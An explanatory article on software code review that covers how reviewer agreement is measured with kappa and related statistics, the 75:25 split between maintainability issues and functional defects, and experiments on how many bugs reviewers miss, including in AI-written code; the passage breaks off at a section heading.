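# Reviewer Agreement on Defects and Design Quality in Software Code Review

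## What is code review, and how is agreement between reviewers measured?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a program, or a change to one, to look for problems, and usually has a say in whether the code is accepted. Software companies and open-source projects both practise it. Programmers expect it to catch bugs, keep code readable and spread knowledge of the code around a team, and two people who review the same code can differ on any of these. Research on code review is usually summarized as showing that reviewers agree about bugs, disagree about readability and design, and let many defects through. Testing that summary requires specifying how agreement is measured, because "agreement between reviewers" has referred to several different measurements, and reviewers can score high on one and low on another. The measurement also needs to be specified when a human reviewer's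 opinion is the standard for judging code written by an AI system.

### One change, from submission to merge

Suppose a programmer changes how an online shop calculates discounts. She edits her own copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared version. Her colleagues see a "diff", which shows the lines she added and removed, and comment on particular lines. She replies or uploads a revised version. On the code-hosting site GitHub, each reviewer finishes by choosing to comment, approve or request changes. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, administrators can require approvals before a merge. Once the approvals are in, the author or a maintainer (a person with authority to merge changes into the project) merges the change. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes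 much the same sequence as the general pattern across tools, but adds a step near the start in which someone assigns the reviewers.

Code review can be very quick. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google, where review is compulsory. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer. The median review took under four hours from start to finish, while earlier studies of AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS found median approval times of roughly 15 to 24 hours. More than 80% of changes went through at most one round of resolving comments. Automatic analysers also check each change, and reviewers see the results next to the human comments.

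Fewer than a quarter of those changes had more than one reviewer, and agreement is hard to study when ordinary review records mostly hold one person's opinion. When a second reviewer does take part, the tool usually displays the first reviewer's comments, so the second opinion is not independent. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied CodeFlow, a Microsoft tool that shows each comment as it arrives to everyone who has the review open. Researchers who want independent judgements generally have to give the same code to several people who cannot see each other's work.

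### Formal inspection and its lighter successor

Code review began as a much heavier process. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described the method Fagan had developed at IBM, now known as formal inspection. Four people made a good-sized team: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project) who ran the inspection, the program's designer, the coder who had implemented the design, and a tester. Each member first studied the material alone, using a checklist and a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections. In the meeting, a "reader", usually the coder, paraphrased the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the team looked for errors and the moderator recorded the type and severity of each. The author then fixed the errors, and the moderator checked the fixes. If more than 5% of the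 material had changed, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan's figures for systems programming were about 150 lines of code an hour in the meeting, sessions of two hours at most, and 90 to 100 person-hours for the whole process.

Fagan kept arguments about design out of the inspection meeting. He defined an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or stops the program from achieving its expected or specified results. The team was to note errors without looking for fixes, redesigning anything or weighing alternative designs. He left discussion of alternatives to the walk-through, a looser kind of meeting led by the code's owner. The separation was incomplete. His report form for code inspections has lines for maintainability and for code comments, and his sample list of errors includes an introductory remark that needs expanding, which he marked as minor.

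Bacchelli and Bird define modern code review, largely by contrast with this, as informal, tool-based and regular. Sadowski and colleagues add that participants need not be present at the same time and that they review changes, not whole programs. The aims have also changed. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski's team that the main reason for introducing review there was to make developers write code that others could understand. Finding bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. Reviews now cover design as well, which caused friction at Google because some teams wanted most of the design complete before the first review, while others wanted to discuss it during the review.

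Pull request reviewers therefore judge more kinds of things than Fagan's inspectors were supposed to, and some of these can't be checked against a specification. An experiment showing that reviewers agree about errors in formal inspection covers only part of what pull request reviewers judge.

### Three kinds of problem in one function

Here is a version of the shop's code for calculating discounts, written in Python. The shop's rule is that an order of 100 or more gets 10% off in Britain and 5% off in France.

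```python
def calc(c, t):
    if c == "UK":
        return t * 0.90 if t > 100 else t
    if c == "FR":
        return t * 0.95 if t > 100 else t
    return t
```

The discount rule covers orders of 100 or more, but the code checks for more than 100, so an order of exactly 100 gets no discount. This is a functional defect, a fault that makes, or can make, the program behave wrongly when it runs. Anyone can check this by running the function with an order of 100.

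A reader can't tell from the names `calc`, `c` and `t` what the function is for. Changing them to `discounted_price`, `country` and `total` would make the code easier to follow without changing its results. A problem that makes code harder to understand or modify but doesn't affect its behaviour is a maintainability issue, which some researchers call an "evolvability defect".

Reviewers might also disagree about the code's structure. One might want to replace the chain of conditions with a table of countries and rates, so that adding a country means adding a row. Another might reply that the conditions are simpler for two countries and that the table isn't needed yet. Either version works once someone has corrected the comparison. An opinion on how code is structured, or on which of several working solutions is better, is a design judgement. Here, the judgement depends on a guess about how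 many countries the shop will ever sell to.

Researchers draw these borders differently. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, defined an evolvability defect as one that makes code less compliant with standards, more error-prone, or harder to modify, extend or understand. They noted that counting error-prone code as functionally defective would empty the evolvability class, because almost any evolvability defect could be said to make later mistakes more likely. When they could not tell which class a finding belonged to, and could not ask the code's author, they called it functional. Their evolvability class includes design questions, the clearest of which fall under "solution approach", a label for findings that call for a different implementation and not just a rearrangement of the existing code. Bacchelli and Bird sorted review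 comments at Microsoft into categories closer to the three here: defects, code improvements and alternative solutions.

Mäntylä and Lassenius found three definitions of "defect" in the literature on code review. The narrowest covers only code that makes the system fail or produce unsatisfactory results when it runs. A wider one includes incorrect code whether or not it ever causes a failure. The widest counts any deviation from quality, and they adopted that one, leaving the review team to agree on what deviated. In the discount function, only the faulty comparison is a defect under the narrowest definition, while the widest also includes the names and, if the team dislikes it, the chain of conditions. Any figure for how well reviewers agree on defects therefore depends on which definition the researchers used.

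### Four things called agreement

Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, read the discount function separately. Both note the poor names, but only Ana notes the faulty comparison, and only Ben proposes the table of rates.

*Detection overlap* is the extent to which independent reviewers find the same defects. Ana and Ben raised three points between them and shared one, so their overlap is a third if every point counts and zero if only the functional defect does. Counting also takes judgment, because the faulty comparison occurs twice, once per country, and if another reviewer had logged it as two defects, someone would have to decide whether the lists match. The overlap doesn't directly show how many problems both reviewers missed. To find that out, a researcher needs either reference bugs, which are known in advance because someone planted or documented them, or a statistical estimate from the overlap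 itself (using capture-recapture, a method covered later with the evidence on overlap).

If Ben then reads Ana's comment about orders of exactly 100, he will very probably accept it immediately. *Verdict agreement* is how often reviewers shown the same alleged defect agree on whether it is one. It can be complete even when detection overlap is zero, because recognising a fault that someone else has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Two reviewers may also both notice the chain of conditions but disagree about whether it is a problem.

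*Rating agreement* is how closely reviewers' scores for the same code match. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, might both rate a function's readability 3 out of 5 but have different reasons. Or they might list the same faults but rate it 2 and 4, because Ben grades more leniently.

The last kind is agreement on the decision to accept. Ana and Ben both request changes, Ana because of the faulty comparison and Ben because of the names. A record of their decisions would show full agreement, although only Ana has noticed that the shop is overcharging customers. Reviewers can also find all the same faults and still decide differently. Google's guidance, which Willison (2019) quoted on his blog, is that reviewers should favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it is imperfect. A reviewer who follows that rule will approve changes that a stricter colleague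 sends back.

Reviewers can agree in one of these four ways and disagree in another, because each depends on something different. Overlap depends on what reviewers happen to notice, and agreement on verdicts depends on whether they share a standard for what counts as wrong. Scores also depend on how each person uses the scale, and decisions on how much imperfection each reviewer will tolerate. An experiment that measures one kind of agreement therefore does not show how much reviewers agree in the other three.

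Some published figures belong to none of the four. Mäntylä and Lassenius report 82% agreement between the two researchers who sorted a set of 95 defects into types after the reviews. This supports their classification, but it is not evidence of whether two reviewers would have found the same defects.

None of the four shows that the reviewers are right, either. Artstein and Poesio (2008) warn in their survey of agreement statistics, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If Ana and Ben had both overlooked the faulty comparison, their agreement would not have revealed it.

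### From percentages to kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, also called raw or observed agreement, which is the number of items on which two people gave the same answer divided by the total number of items. Some of these matches would happen by chance. Two reviewers who accepted or rejected changes by tossing coins would agree half the time on average, and with three equally likely options they would agree a third of the time. Artstein and Poesio point out that a scale with fewer categories therefore produces higher percentages by chance alone.

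Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what guessing would give. For two raters and a fixed set of categories, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. The numerator is the raters' actual agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

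Take two reviewers who judge the same 100 changes:

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two reviewers both accept 80 of the 100 changes and both reject 5, so their raw agreement is 85%. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each reviewer kept the same overall acceptance rate but chose at random which changes to accept. Both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the changes and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, so expected agreement is about 78%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

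Kappa is only 0.31 despite 85% raw agreement because both reviewers accept nearly every change. They would therefore agree on most changes by chance, which leaves only 22 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. If the 15 split decisions stayed the same but the other 85 were divided into 43 joint acceptances and 42 joint rejections, raw agreement would still be 85%, but expected agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70.

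In a more extreme case, the second reviewer approves all 100 changes without opening them. Raw agreement with the first reviewer, who accepts 88, rises to 88%, but kappa falls to zero because 88% is the agreement expected by chance.

When one category is much more common than the others, raters can agree on most items and still score near or below chance. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong to one category, so chance agreement is 90.5% and raters who agree on 90% of items do worse than chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports a real case in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Nearly every trial had randomised individuals, and one evaluator never used the other category.

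Zec and colleagues regard such low values as a distortion and recommend always using Gwet's AC1 instead, because lopsided categories do not inflate its estimate of chance agreement. That advice seems too strong for code review. AC1 is about 0.81 for the table above, which is closer to the 85%, but it is about 0.86 for the reviewer who approved everything unread. A measure that can be higher when a reviewer doesn't read the code is a poor guide to whether reviewers can tell good changes from bad.

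Kappa has its own weakness here because it depends heavily on a few rejections. If both reviewers had rejected just two of the changes they split on, one that only the first had rejected and one that only the second had, kappa would have been 0.44. The counts in the table are more useful than either coefficient. Of the 20 changes that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 5.

### Other statistics, and why their values do not compare

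Kappa suits two raters and unordered categories, but studies of code review often have more raters, or use scores or rankings. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can treat a 2 versus a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items scored. Kendall's W, used for rankings, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every rater put the items in the same order.

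The same value can mean different things on different coefficients. Unrelated judgements score about 0 on kappa, but two reviewers with unrelated rankings score about 0.5 on Kendall's W, because with only two raters W reaches 0 only if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. The customary labels don't transfer between coefficients either. Zec and colleagues cite the convention that a kappa above 0.6 indicates high agreement and one below 0.4 discordance. By that convention the 100 decisions in the table are discordant, while AC1, with the same cut-offs, would put them well within the high range. Even two kappas should be compared alongside their tables. Artstein and Poesio work through a case with 70% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.35, slightly higher than the 0.31 that results from 85% agreement here, because their judgements were spread more evenly across the categories.

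The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give very different results for the same ratings. In *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, Tinsley and Weiss (1975) imagine three judges who score ten people on a nine-point scale. The judges rank the people in the same order, but the second always gives two points more than the first, and the third two points more than the second. The correlation is 1.00 if the calculation ignores differences in the judges' general level and 0.18 if it counts them as error. A team that only wants to know which of its files are the worst can use the first version, because a harsh reviewer doesn't change the ranking. A team that sends back every file scoring below 4 needs the second, because whether a file passes can depend on who reviewed it.

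## What kinds of problems do reviewers report?

Reviewers mostly report maintainability issues. The usual figure is 75%, with functional defects making up the other 25%. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of how people review the instruction files that guide coding agents, still cites it as the classic finding. If the figure is right, experiments on whether reviewers agree about bugs cover only about a quarter of what reviewers raise. The figure is a share of the problems that reviewers reported, not of all the problems in the code, so it can't show that reviewers are bad at finding bugs, although it gets quoted as evidence that they are.

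### Where the 75% comes from

Mäntylä and Lassenius took their data from a company and a university course on software quality. The company makes engineering design software and has three products, each with more than a million lines of C and C++. Mäntylä sat in on nine of its review meetings, recorded them and listed every problem that came up. In the course, 87 students reviewed Java classes of about 190 lines. They prepared alone, for 88 minutes on average, then met in groups and handed in 23 joint lists of defects.

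Reviewers at the company reported 388 defects and the students reported 371, counting any deviation from quality as a defect. In both settings, more than 70% of the findings had no effect on the program's visible behavior. Functional defects made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students. The rest were false positives, reported issues that turned out not to be problems. Excluding these, maintainability issues made up 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students', so the share in this study was closer to four in five than to three in four.

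Mäntylä and Lassenius sorted the maintainability issues into three groups:

- **Documentation** covers names and comments, along with declarations that mainly inform the reader, such as marking a variable as one that never changes.
- **Visual representation** covers indentation and blank lines.
- **Structure** covers code that is in the wrong place, duplicated or never used, and also "solution approach", where the reviewer wants a different implementation.

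They merged earlier schemes for functional defects into seven classes: logic, missing or wrong checks, mishandled data or memory, faulty calls to other parts of the system, timing faults between concurrent threads, faults in supporting libraries or configuration, and larger defects such as an incomplete feature. In the discount function from the previous section, the faulty comparison is a logic defect, the poor names are a documentation issue, and the proposal to use a table of rates concerns the solution approach.

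Layout accounted for only about 10% of the maintainability issues in both settings, while structure accounted for 55% at the company and 44% among the students. The professionals more often wanted to move functionality from one class to another, and occasionally asked for a new class. The students tended to pick out single statements and unnecessary variables. The students' programs were much smaller, which explains some of the difference, but Mäntylä and Lassenius also thought that seeing a better approach depended heavily on the reviewer's skill and experience. If so, reviewers with different backgrounds will raise different structural issues about the same code.

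### Counts from other projects

Mäntylä and Lassenius were testing an earlier claim by Siy and Votta (2001) in *Does the Modern Code Inspection Have Value?* Siy and Votta examined data from 130 inspection sessions and classed 18% of the findings as functional defects, 60% as maintainability issues and 22% as false positives. They concluded that inspection was still valuable "as a maintenance tool" even if better technology had made it less useful for detecting defects. Without the false positives, 77% of the findings were maintainability issues, the same share as at the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied. Siy and Votta's higher rate of false positives may come from their use of repair forms, which were completed after the code's author had made the fixes. The author could dismiss a point that the reviewers had considered a defect.

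Review comments are also an imperfect record of what review changes, because authors ignore some comments and fix some things that nobody mentioned. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) therefore compared the code authors submitted with the code reviewers finally accepted, and classified the differences. They considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. Across 1,469 changes made during review, the maintainability share was 81% in a random sample of ConQAT's tasks, 75% in its 100 most recent tasks and 69% in GROMACS. Between 7% and 35% of review comments led to no change, and 10% to 22% of changes had no recorded comment behind them. The maintainability share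 was still much the same, which is good evidence that it doesn't come from reviewers making minor remarks that authors then ignore.

Beller and colleagues also modelled the number of changes in 973 ConQAT tasks and found that knowing who the reviewer was did not significantly improve the prediction. ConQAT's developers attributed this to having worked together for years. The result does not show that reviewers would agree on what to change, because each task had only one reviewer, and two people who each ask for five changes may not ask for the same five.

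The largest recent count has a somewhat higher share of functional defects. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, collected 2,269 pull requests in five programming languages to test AI reviewers. A language model extracted roughly 5,400 problems that human reviewers had raised, and experienced developers checked the results. About 65% were maintainability issues and 35% functional defects. The sample includes only merged pull requests that went through at least two rounds of review, whereas most changes at Google needed no more than one, so it isn't typical. Changes that need more rounds may well have more problems.

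| Data | What the researchers counted | Maintainability | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine company reviews | Defects raised in meetings | 77% | 23% |
| 23 student reviews | Defects on group lists | 85% | 15% |
| 130 inspection sessions | Issues on repair forms | 77% | 23% |
| ConQAT, random sample | Changes made during review | 81% | 19% |
| ConQAT, latest 100 tasks | Changes made during review | 75% | 25% |
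| GROMACS | Changes made during review | 69% | 31% |
| 2,269 multi-round pull requests | Problems raised by reviewers | 65% | 35% |

Where researchers recorded false positives, the percentages exclude them. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted doubtful cases as functional, as did Beller's team, so the functional shares in both studies are more likely to be too high than too low. The rough pattern has held for 25 years across companies, students and volunteers, but a range of 65% to 85% is too wide to treat 75:25 as a constant.

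### Why the ratio varies

Testing before review removes functional defects that reviewers might otherwise have reported. The company's developers had tried out their features before each review, and the students had run unit tests, which check small pieces of a program automatically. Mäntylä and Lassenius compared eight data sets, including their own, and in seven of them maintainability issues made up more than half of the defects. One experiment had an unusually high share of functional defects, and its code had passed only tests of minimal functionality. Mäntylä and Lassenius excluded some other data because the reviewers had read the code before compiling it and had reported many syntax errors.

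Automatic builds and tests now commonly run before a human reviewer opens a pull request. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which more than 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up such checks. They argue that these checks let reviewers concentrate more on design and architecture. A low share of comments about functional defects may therefore mean that a project's tests are working well.

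Running style checkers before review raises the share of functional defects among the problems reviewers report, because the tools remove maintainability issues. In *Concerns identified in code review*, Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022) sorted 417 concerns from seven open-source Java projects into 116 types, a much finer classification than the earlier ones. The most common type, with 22 cases, was a stray space at the end of a line. Documentation for programmers who call the code made up 16.3% of the concerns, logic and functionality 14.1%, and design 7.4%. They judged that tools could have detected 157 of the 417 concerns without any false alarms. If the projects had run such tools first, 260 concerns would have remained, and the share for logic and functionality would have risen from 14% to 22% even though reviewers would have found no more bugs.

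The ratio also depends on what researchers count. Most of Mäntylä and Lassenius's findings would not be defects under the narrowest of the three definitions in the previous section. Smaller decisions also affect the ratio. Zheng and colleagues counted requests for more tests, about 9% of their total, as maintainability issues. Excluding those requests lowers the maintainability share from 65% to 62%.

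AI reviewers can reverse the 75:25 ratio. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, that developers had replied to between September 2023 and September 2025. About 76% concerned functional matters and 24% maintainability. Developers rejected 56% of the comments, in 43% of those cases because the alleged problem did not exist. They rejected functional and maintainability comments at almost the same rate, so about three-quarters of the remaining comments were still functional. False alarms therefore don't explain the reversal. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) similarly reports that four automated tools raised design, documentation and maintainability much less often than human reviewers did. The 75:25 ratio thus partly reflects what human reviewers choose to comment on.

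### Do code reviews find bugs?

Programmers at Microsoft expected code review to find more defects than it did. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers classified 570 review comments, only 78 (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) were about code improvements such as readability and the removal of unused code. The 14% is not directly comparable to the 25% in other studies, because Bacchelli and Bird sampled whole discussions and counted every message, including questions and answers. If we count only the comments on defects and code improvements, defects are 32%, which is within the range in the table.

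More worryingly, Bacchelli and Bird found that most of the defects reviewers noticed were simple ones, such as an overlooked corner case or a mistake in operator precedence. Of the 78 comments, 65 concerned logic and five concerned security. They think reviewers often don't understand a change well enough to find anything deeper. Programmers in the survey rated finding defects as the purpose that required the most understanding, well above improving code, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. This testimony fits the pattern in the comments, but the researchers did not measure how many defects the reviewers had missed.

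Two years later, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) put this gap in the title of their paper, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. The text, a short summary of a talk about experience at Microsoft, makes the weaker claim that reviews *often* fail to find functional defects serious enough to block a change. As evidence, it reports that about 15% of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect and at least 50% concern maintainability. It gives no figure for blocking defects or for the total number of bugs in the reviewed code. At the 15% rate, a department that writes 1,000 review comments a month would still flag about 150 possible defects.

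A ratio like this can't show how good reviewers are at finding bugs. Suppose a program has 10 functional defects and 30 maintainability issues, and its reviewers find them all. Maintainability issues make up 75% of their list. If the program instead had 100 functional defects and the reviewers found 10 of them, along with the same 30 maintainability issues, the percentage would be the same, but they would have missed 90 bugs. Researchers need reference bugs to tell the two cases apart.

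The same gap makes it hard to interpret what is missing from the lists. Gunawardena and colleagues found no security concerns among their 417, which could mean the code was secure or that nobody noticed its vulnerabilities. The pull requests that Zheng and colleagues collected are even less informative about missed bugs, because the team deliberately excluded any that were later found to have introduced one.

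According to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025), Thongtanunam and colleagues found that reviews of defective files often discussed maintainability rather than functional problems. Reviewers may have missed the bugs because they were focused on style, or the bugs may have been hard to see, which left only maintainability to write about.

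### What a finding is worth

Counting comments gives a stray space the same weight as a fault that overcharges customers. If a functional finding is worth more than three maintainability findings on average, the functional quarter of a 75:25 list accounts for most of its value. Practitioners seem to value functional comments more. In a survey by Turzo and Bosu, which the same 2025 paper describes, the five kinds of comment ranked most useful concerned functional defects, validation, logic, interfaces and solution approach. Documentation, code organisation and layout ranked lower. However, the survey doesn't measure how much more useful one kind of comment is than another.

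Severity ratings also show that a simple count of problems can be misleading. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 22% of the problems that reviewers raised were in the lowest class, which is purely cosmetic, and 23% were in the three highest, which start at a major loss of functionality. Only about 3% of all the problems were bad enough to block work, crash the program or lose data.

Maintainability issues also do harm, but later, by slowing down work on the code. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that each compared a well-structured system with a poorly structured one that did the same job. In one, programmers took 28% longer to add features to the poorly structured system and 36% longer to fix errors in it. In the other, changes to requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer. These figures are for whole systems and don't measure the effect of a single badly chosen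 name. The harm also depends on how long the software will stay in use, since tidying a program has no benefit if no one will modify it again.

Comments on solution approach fall within the 75% classed as maintainability issues, yet practitioners rank them among the most useful kinds of comment, which makes the 75% hard to dismiss as trivia. Their value is also hard to verify. Mäntylä and Lassenius acknowledged that a different solution might turn out, years later, to be worse than the code it replaced, and that they could not estimate how often this would happen.

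## How many defects does a reviewer miss?

Someone who reviews unfamiliar code alone usually misses a large share of its functional defects. In three experiments in which the researchers knew the defects in advance, the detection rate (the share of known defects a reviewer finds) was between 17% and 67% on average, depending on the code and the order in which reviewers read it.

### Experiments with known defects

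Early experiments compared reading code with running it. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978), 59 highly experienced data-processing professionals looked for errors in a small program, using seven methods between them. Walkthroughs and inspections found errors about as well as the methods that used a computer. Individuals differed enormously in how many errors they found, and some methods were better at exposing certain types of error.

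Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, studied 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. Each person tested three programs from a set of four, which contained 34 faults in all, most of them made by the original programmers. The code readers followed a strict method in which they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these descriptions into one of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. Among the professionals, code reading found more faults than running tests, whether the tests came from the specification or aimed to execute every statement. In one group of students, code reading did as well as tests based on the specification, and in the other, no technique did better than the others. The programs had no comments, which probably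 put the readers at a disadvantage.

Both studies are good evidence that reading code is a reasonable way to look for faults. But they compare reading with testing, and a technique can match testing and still miss many faults.

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, measured detection in a setting much closer to a pull request. They recruited developers online to review changes to JPacman, an open-source Pac-Man game, in a browser tool that showed the old and new code side by side. One change contained four bugs and two maintainability issues, and the other contained five bugs and three maintainability issues. The 92 developers completed 154 reviews. Most programmed every day, and 62% reviewed code at least weekly. They had no time limit and spent between five and a half and seven minutes on average. A remark counted only if it was in the right place and correctly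 identified the problem.

Some reviewers saw the production code (the code that users run) first, some saw the tests first, and some saw only the production code. The first group found 33% of the bugs in the production code, and the other two groups found 28%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers knew that their task was to find bugs, had no deadline, and still missed about seven in ten. Carelessness doesn't explain much of this, because the researchers had excluded any review that lasted less than five minutes and produced no remarks.

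Beginners had a similar rate on a different program. Albayrak and Davenport (2010), in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, gave 88 first-year students about 100 lines of Java with six functional defects. The students had trained in inspection earlier that day and used a checklist. They found an average of 1.6 to 2.3 of the six defects, depending on which version of the code they read, and each also reported five to seven false positives.

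The highest rates come from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), an experiment on how well people understand code they wrote themselves, wrote with an AI system's help, or had never seen. Thirty-five students, academics and software developers completed two short Java tasks, one alone and one with a chatbot. The researchers then planted four faults in each solution, and five in a ready-made solution to a third task. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it. They found 67% of the faults in the code they had never seen.

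| Reviewers | Code | Known defects | Time | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 first-year students | About 100 lines of Java | 6 | Fixed session | 27–39% |
| 92 developers | Production code in two Java changes | 4 or 5 per change, tests included | No limit; 5.5–7 minutes on average | 28–33% |
| Those of the 92 who also saw tests | Test code in the same changes | As above | No limit; 6.5–7 minutes on average | 17–40% |
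| 35 students, academics and developers | One Java method, never seen before | 5 | Own pace; 4 minutes on average | 67% |
| The same 35 | A method written with a chatbot | 4 | Own pace; 2.5 minutes on average | 80% |
| The same 35 | A method they wrote alone | 4 | Own pace; 2 minutes on average | 88.5% |

The ranges in the table span averages for different versions of the code or different reading orders, so individual reviewers vary more than these ranges. Among Albayrak and Davenport's students, the standard deviation was about 1.3 defects, which is large compared with the average of two.

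The gap between roughly 30% and 67% is probably due more to the tasks than to the people. Oertel's participants knew that someone had tampered with the code. They had a single method to check, with a description of what it should do and an example of its use. Spadini's developers had to understand a change to a project they had never worked on.

Ordinary review differs from all of these experiments, and some of the differences raise the rate while others lower it. Reviewers at work often know the code already and will suffer if a bug gets through, so they may do better than volunteers reading a stranger's game. On the other hand, Spadini's team put in more bugs than real changes contain, to get enough data. A reviewer who has just found two bugs has a good reason to look for a third, whereas most changes at work may contain nothing serious. It would be a mistake to apply 30%, or any other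 figure in the table, to a particular team. Still, even in the easiest version of the task with unfamiliar code, reviewers missed a third of the faults.

### When AI wrote the code

Two of the three ready-made solutions in Oertel and colleagues' experiment came from a language model, and the third came from a widely used open-source library. The researchers added faults to the working code by hand, for example by adding one to a number, negating a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. The 67% therefore mostly measures how well people notice faults introduced into correct AI-written code. A model's own mistakes could be harder to spot, particularly if the code implements a misreading of the requirements neatly and consistently.

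The experiment is more informative about people who submit AI-written code. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written alone, but 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot. They also needed about 22% less time per fault in code they had written alone, after adjustment for differences between tasks and people, though this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well, and ten people admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

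These were single methods, written with a fairly small model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. Coding agents now produce much larger changes with less human involvement, so the gap may well be wider in practice. The person submitting a change has traditionally understood it best and could catch what the reviewer missed, but if an agent wrote the change, possibly nobody understands it well enough to do that.

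Reviewers may also behave differently if they believe that AI wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each of these passages had the label for some participants but not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. The jumps their eyes made between points, which tend to get shorter when someone reads closely, were about the same length with or without the label. Twenty of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code.

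Khojah's team planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic but did not score whether anyone found them. In Spadini and colleagues' study, reviewers who spent longer found more of the bugs in test code, but time made no significant difference to how many they found in production code.

### Why reviewers miss defects

The best-supported explanation is that reviewers don't understand the code well enough. Bacchelli and Bird suspected this at Microsoft, and Oertel's experiment, which compared the same people on familiar and unfamiliar code, supports them. After adjustment, participants took about 87 seconds to find each fault in unfamiliar code and 33 seconds in their own. In unfamiliar code, 13% of the places they marked were not faults, compared with about 2% in their own. People who rated their understanding of a solution one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20% less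 time per fault.

However, some of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original. A reviewer has no original to remember, so understanding the code as well as its author does would help a reviewer less than it helped the participants.

General programming experience is a poor substitute for knowing the code. In Spadini's experiment, neither years of professional experience nor frequency of reviewing predicted how many production bugs a developer found. Oertel and colleagues found that people who rated their programming skills higher found faults faster, but that each additional year of professional experience was associated with slightly slower detection. Their sample was small and included many students, so the second result may not mean much.

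Finding a defect can also depend on domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of what the software is supposed to do. In the discount function from the first section, only someone who knows that orders of exactly 100 qualify can see that the comparison is wrong. The experiments mostly removed this difficulty. Oertel's participants had a written description of the correct behaviour, and Spadini's team chose a project whose requirements everyone would know well. Reviewers at work often have to reconstruct the requirements from a short message, and may miss defects that these participants would have caught.

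#### Order, size and attention

The order in which reviewers read the files affects which defects they miss. Spadini's reviewers found 40% of the bugs in test code if they saw the tests first, but only 17% if they saw the production code first. However, those who started with the tests found only 8% of the maintainability issues in production code, compared with 21% for those who started with the production code. The average review took about as long either way. Reviewers seem to have limited attention and to give more of it to whatever they open first.

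This matters more because many reviewers don't choose the order deliberately. Spadini's team also surveyed 103 developers, and 15 of them pointed out that review tools list files alphabetically and that people read them in that order. Others considered tests less important than production code, or said they couldn't judge a test before they understood the code it tested. One admitted to getting sloppier as a review went on and preferring to save their careful reading for production code.

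Large changes presumably make all of this worse, but reviewers can miss most of the defects in a small change too. Albayrak and Davenport's students missed more than 60% of the defects in about 100 lines.

#### Knowing what to look for

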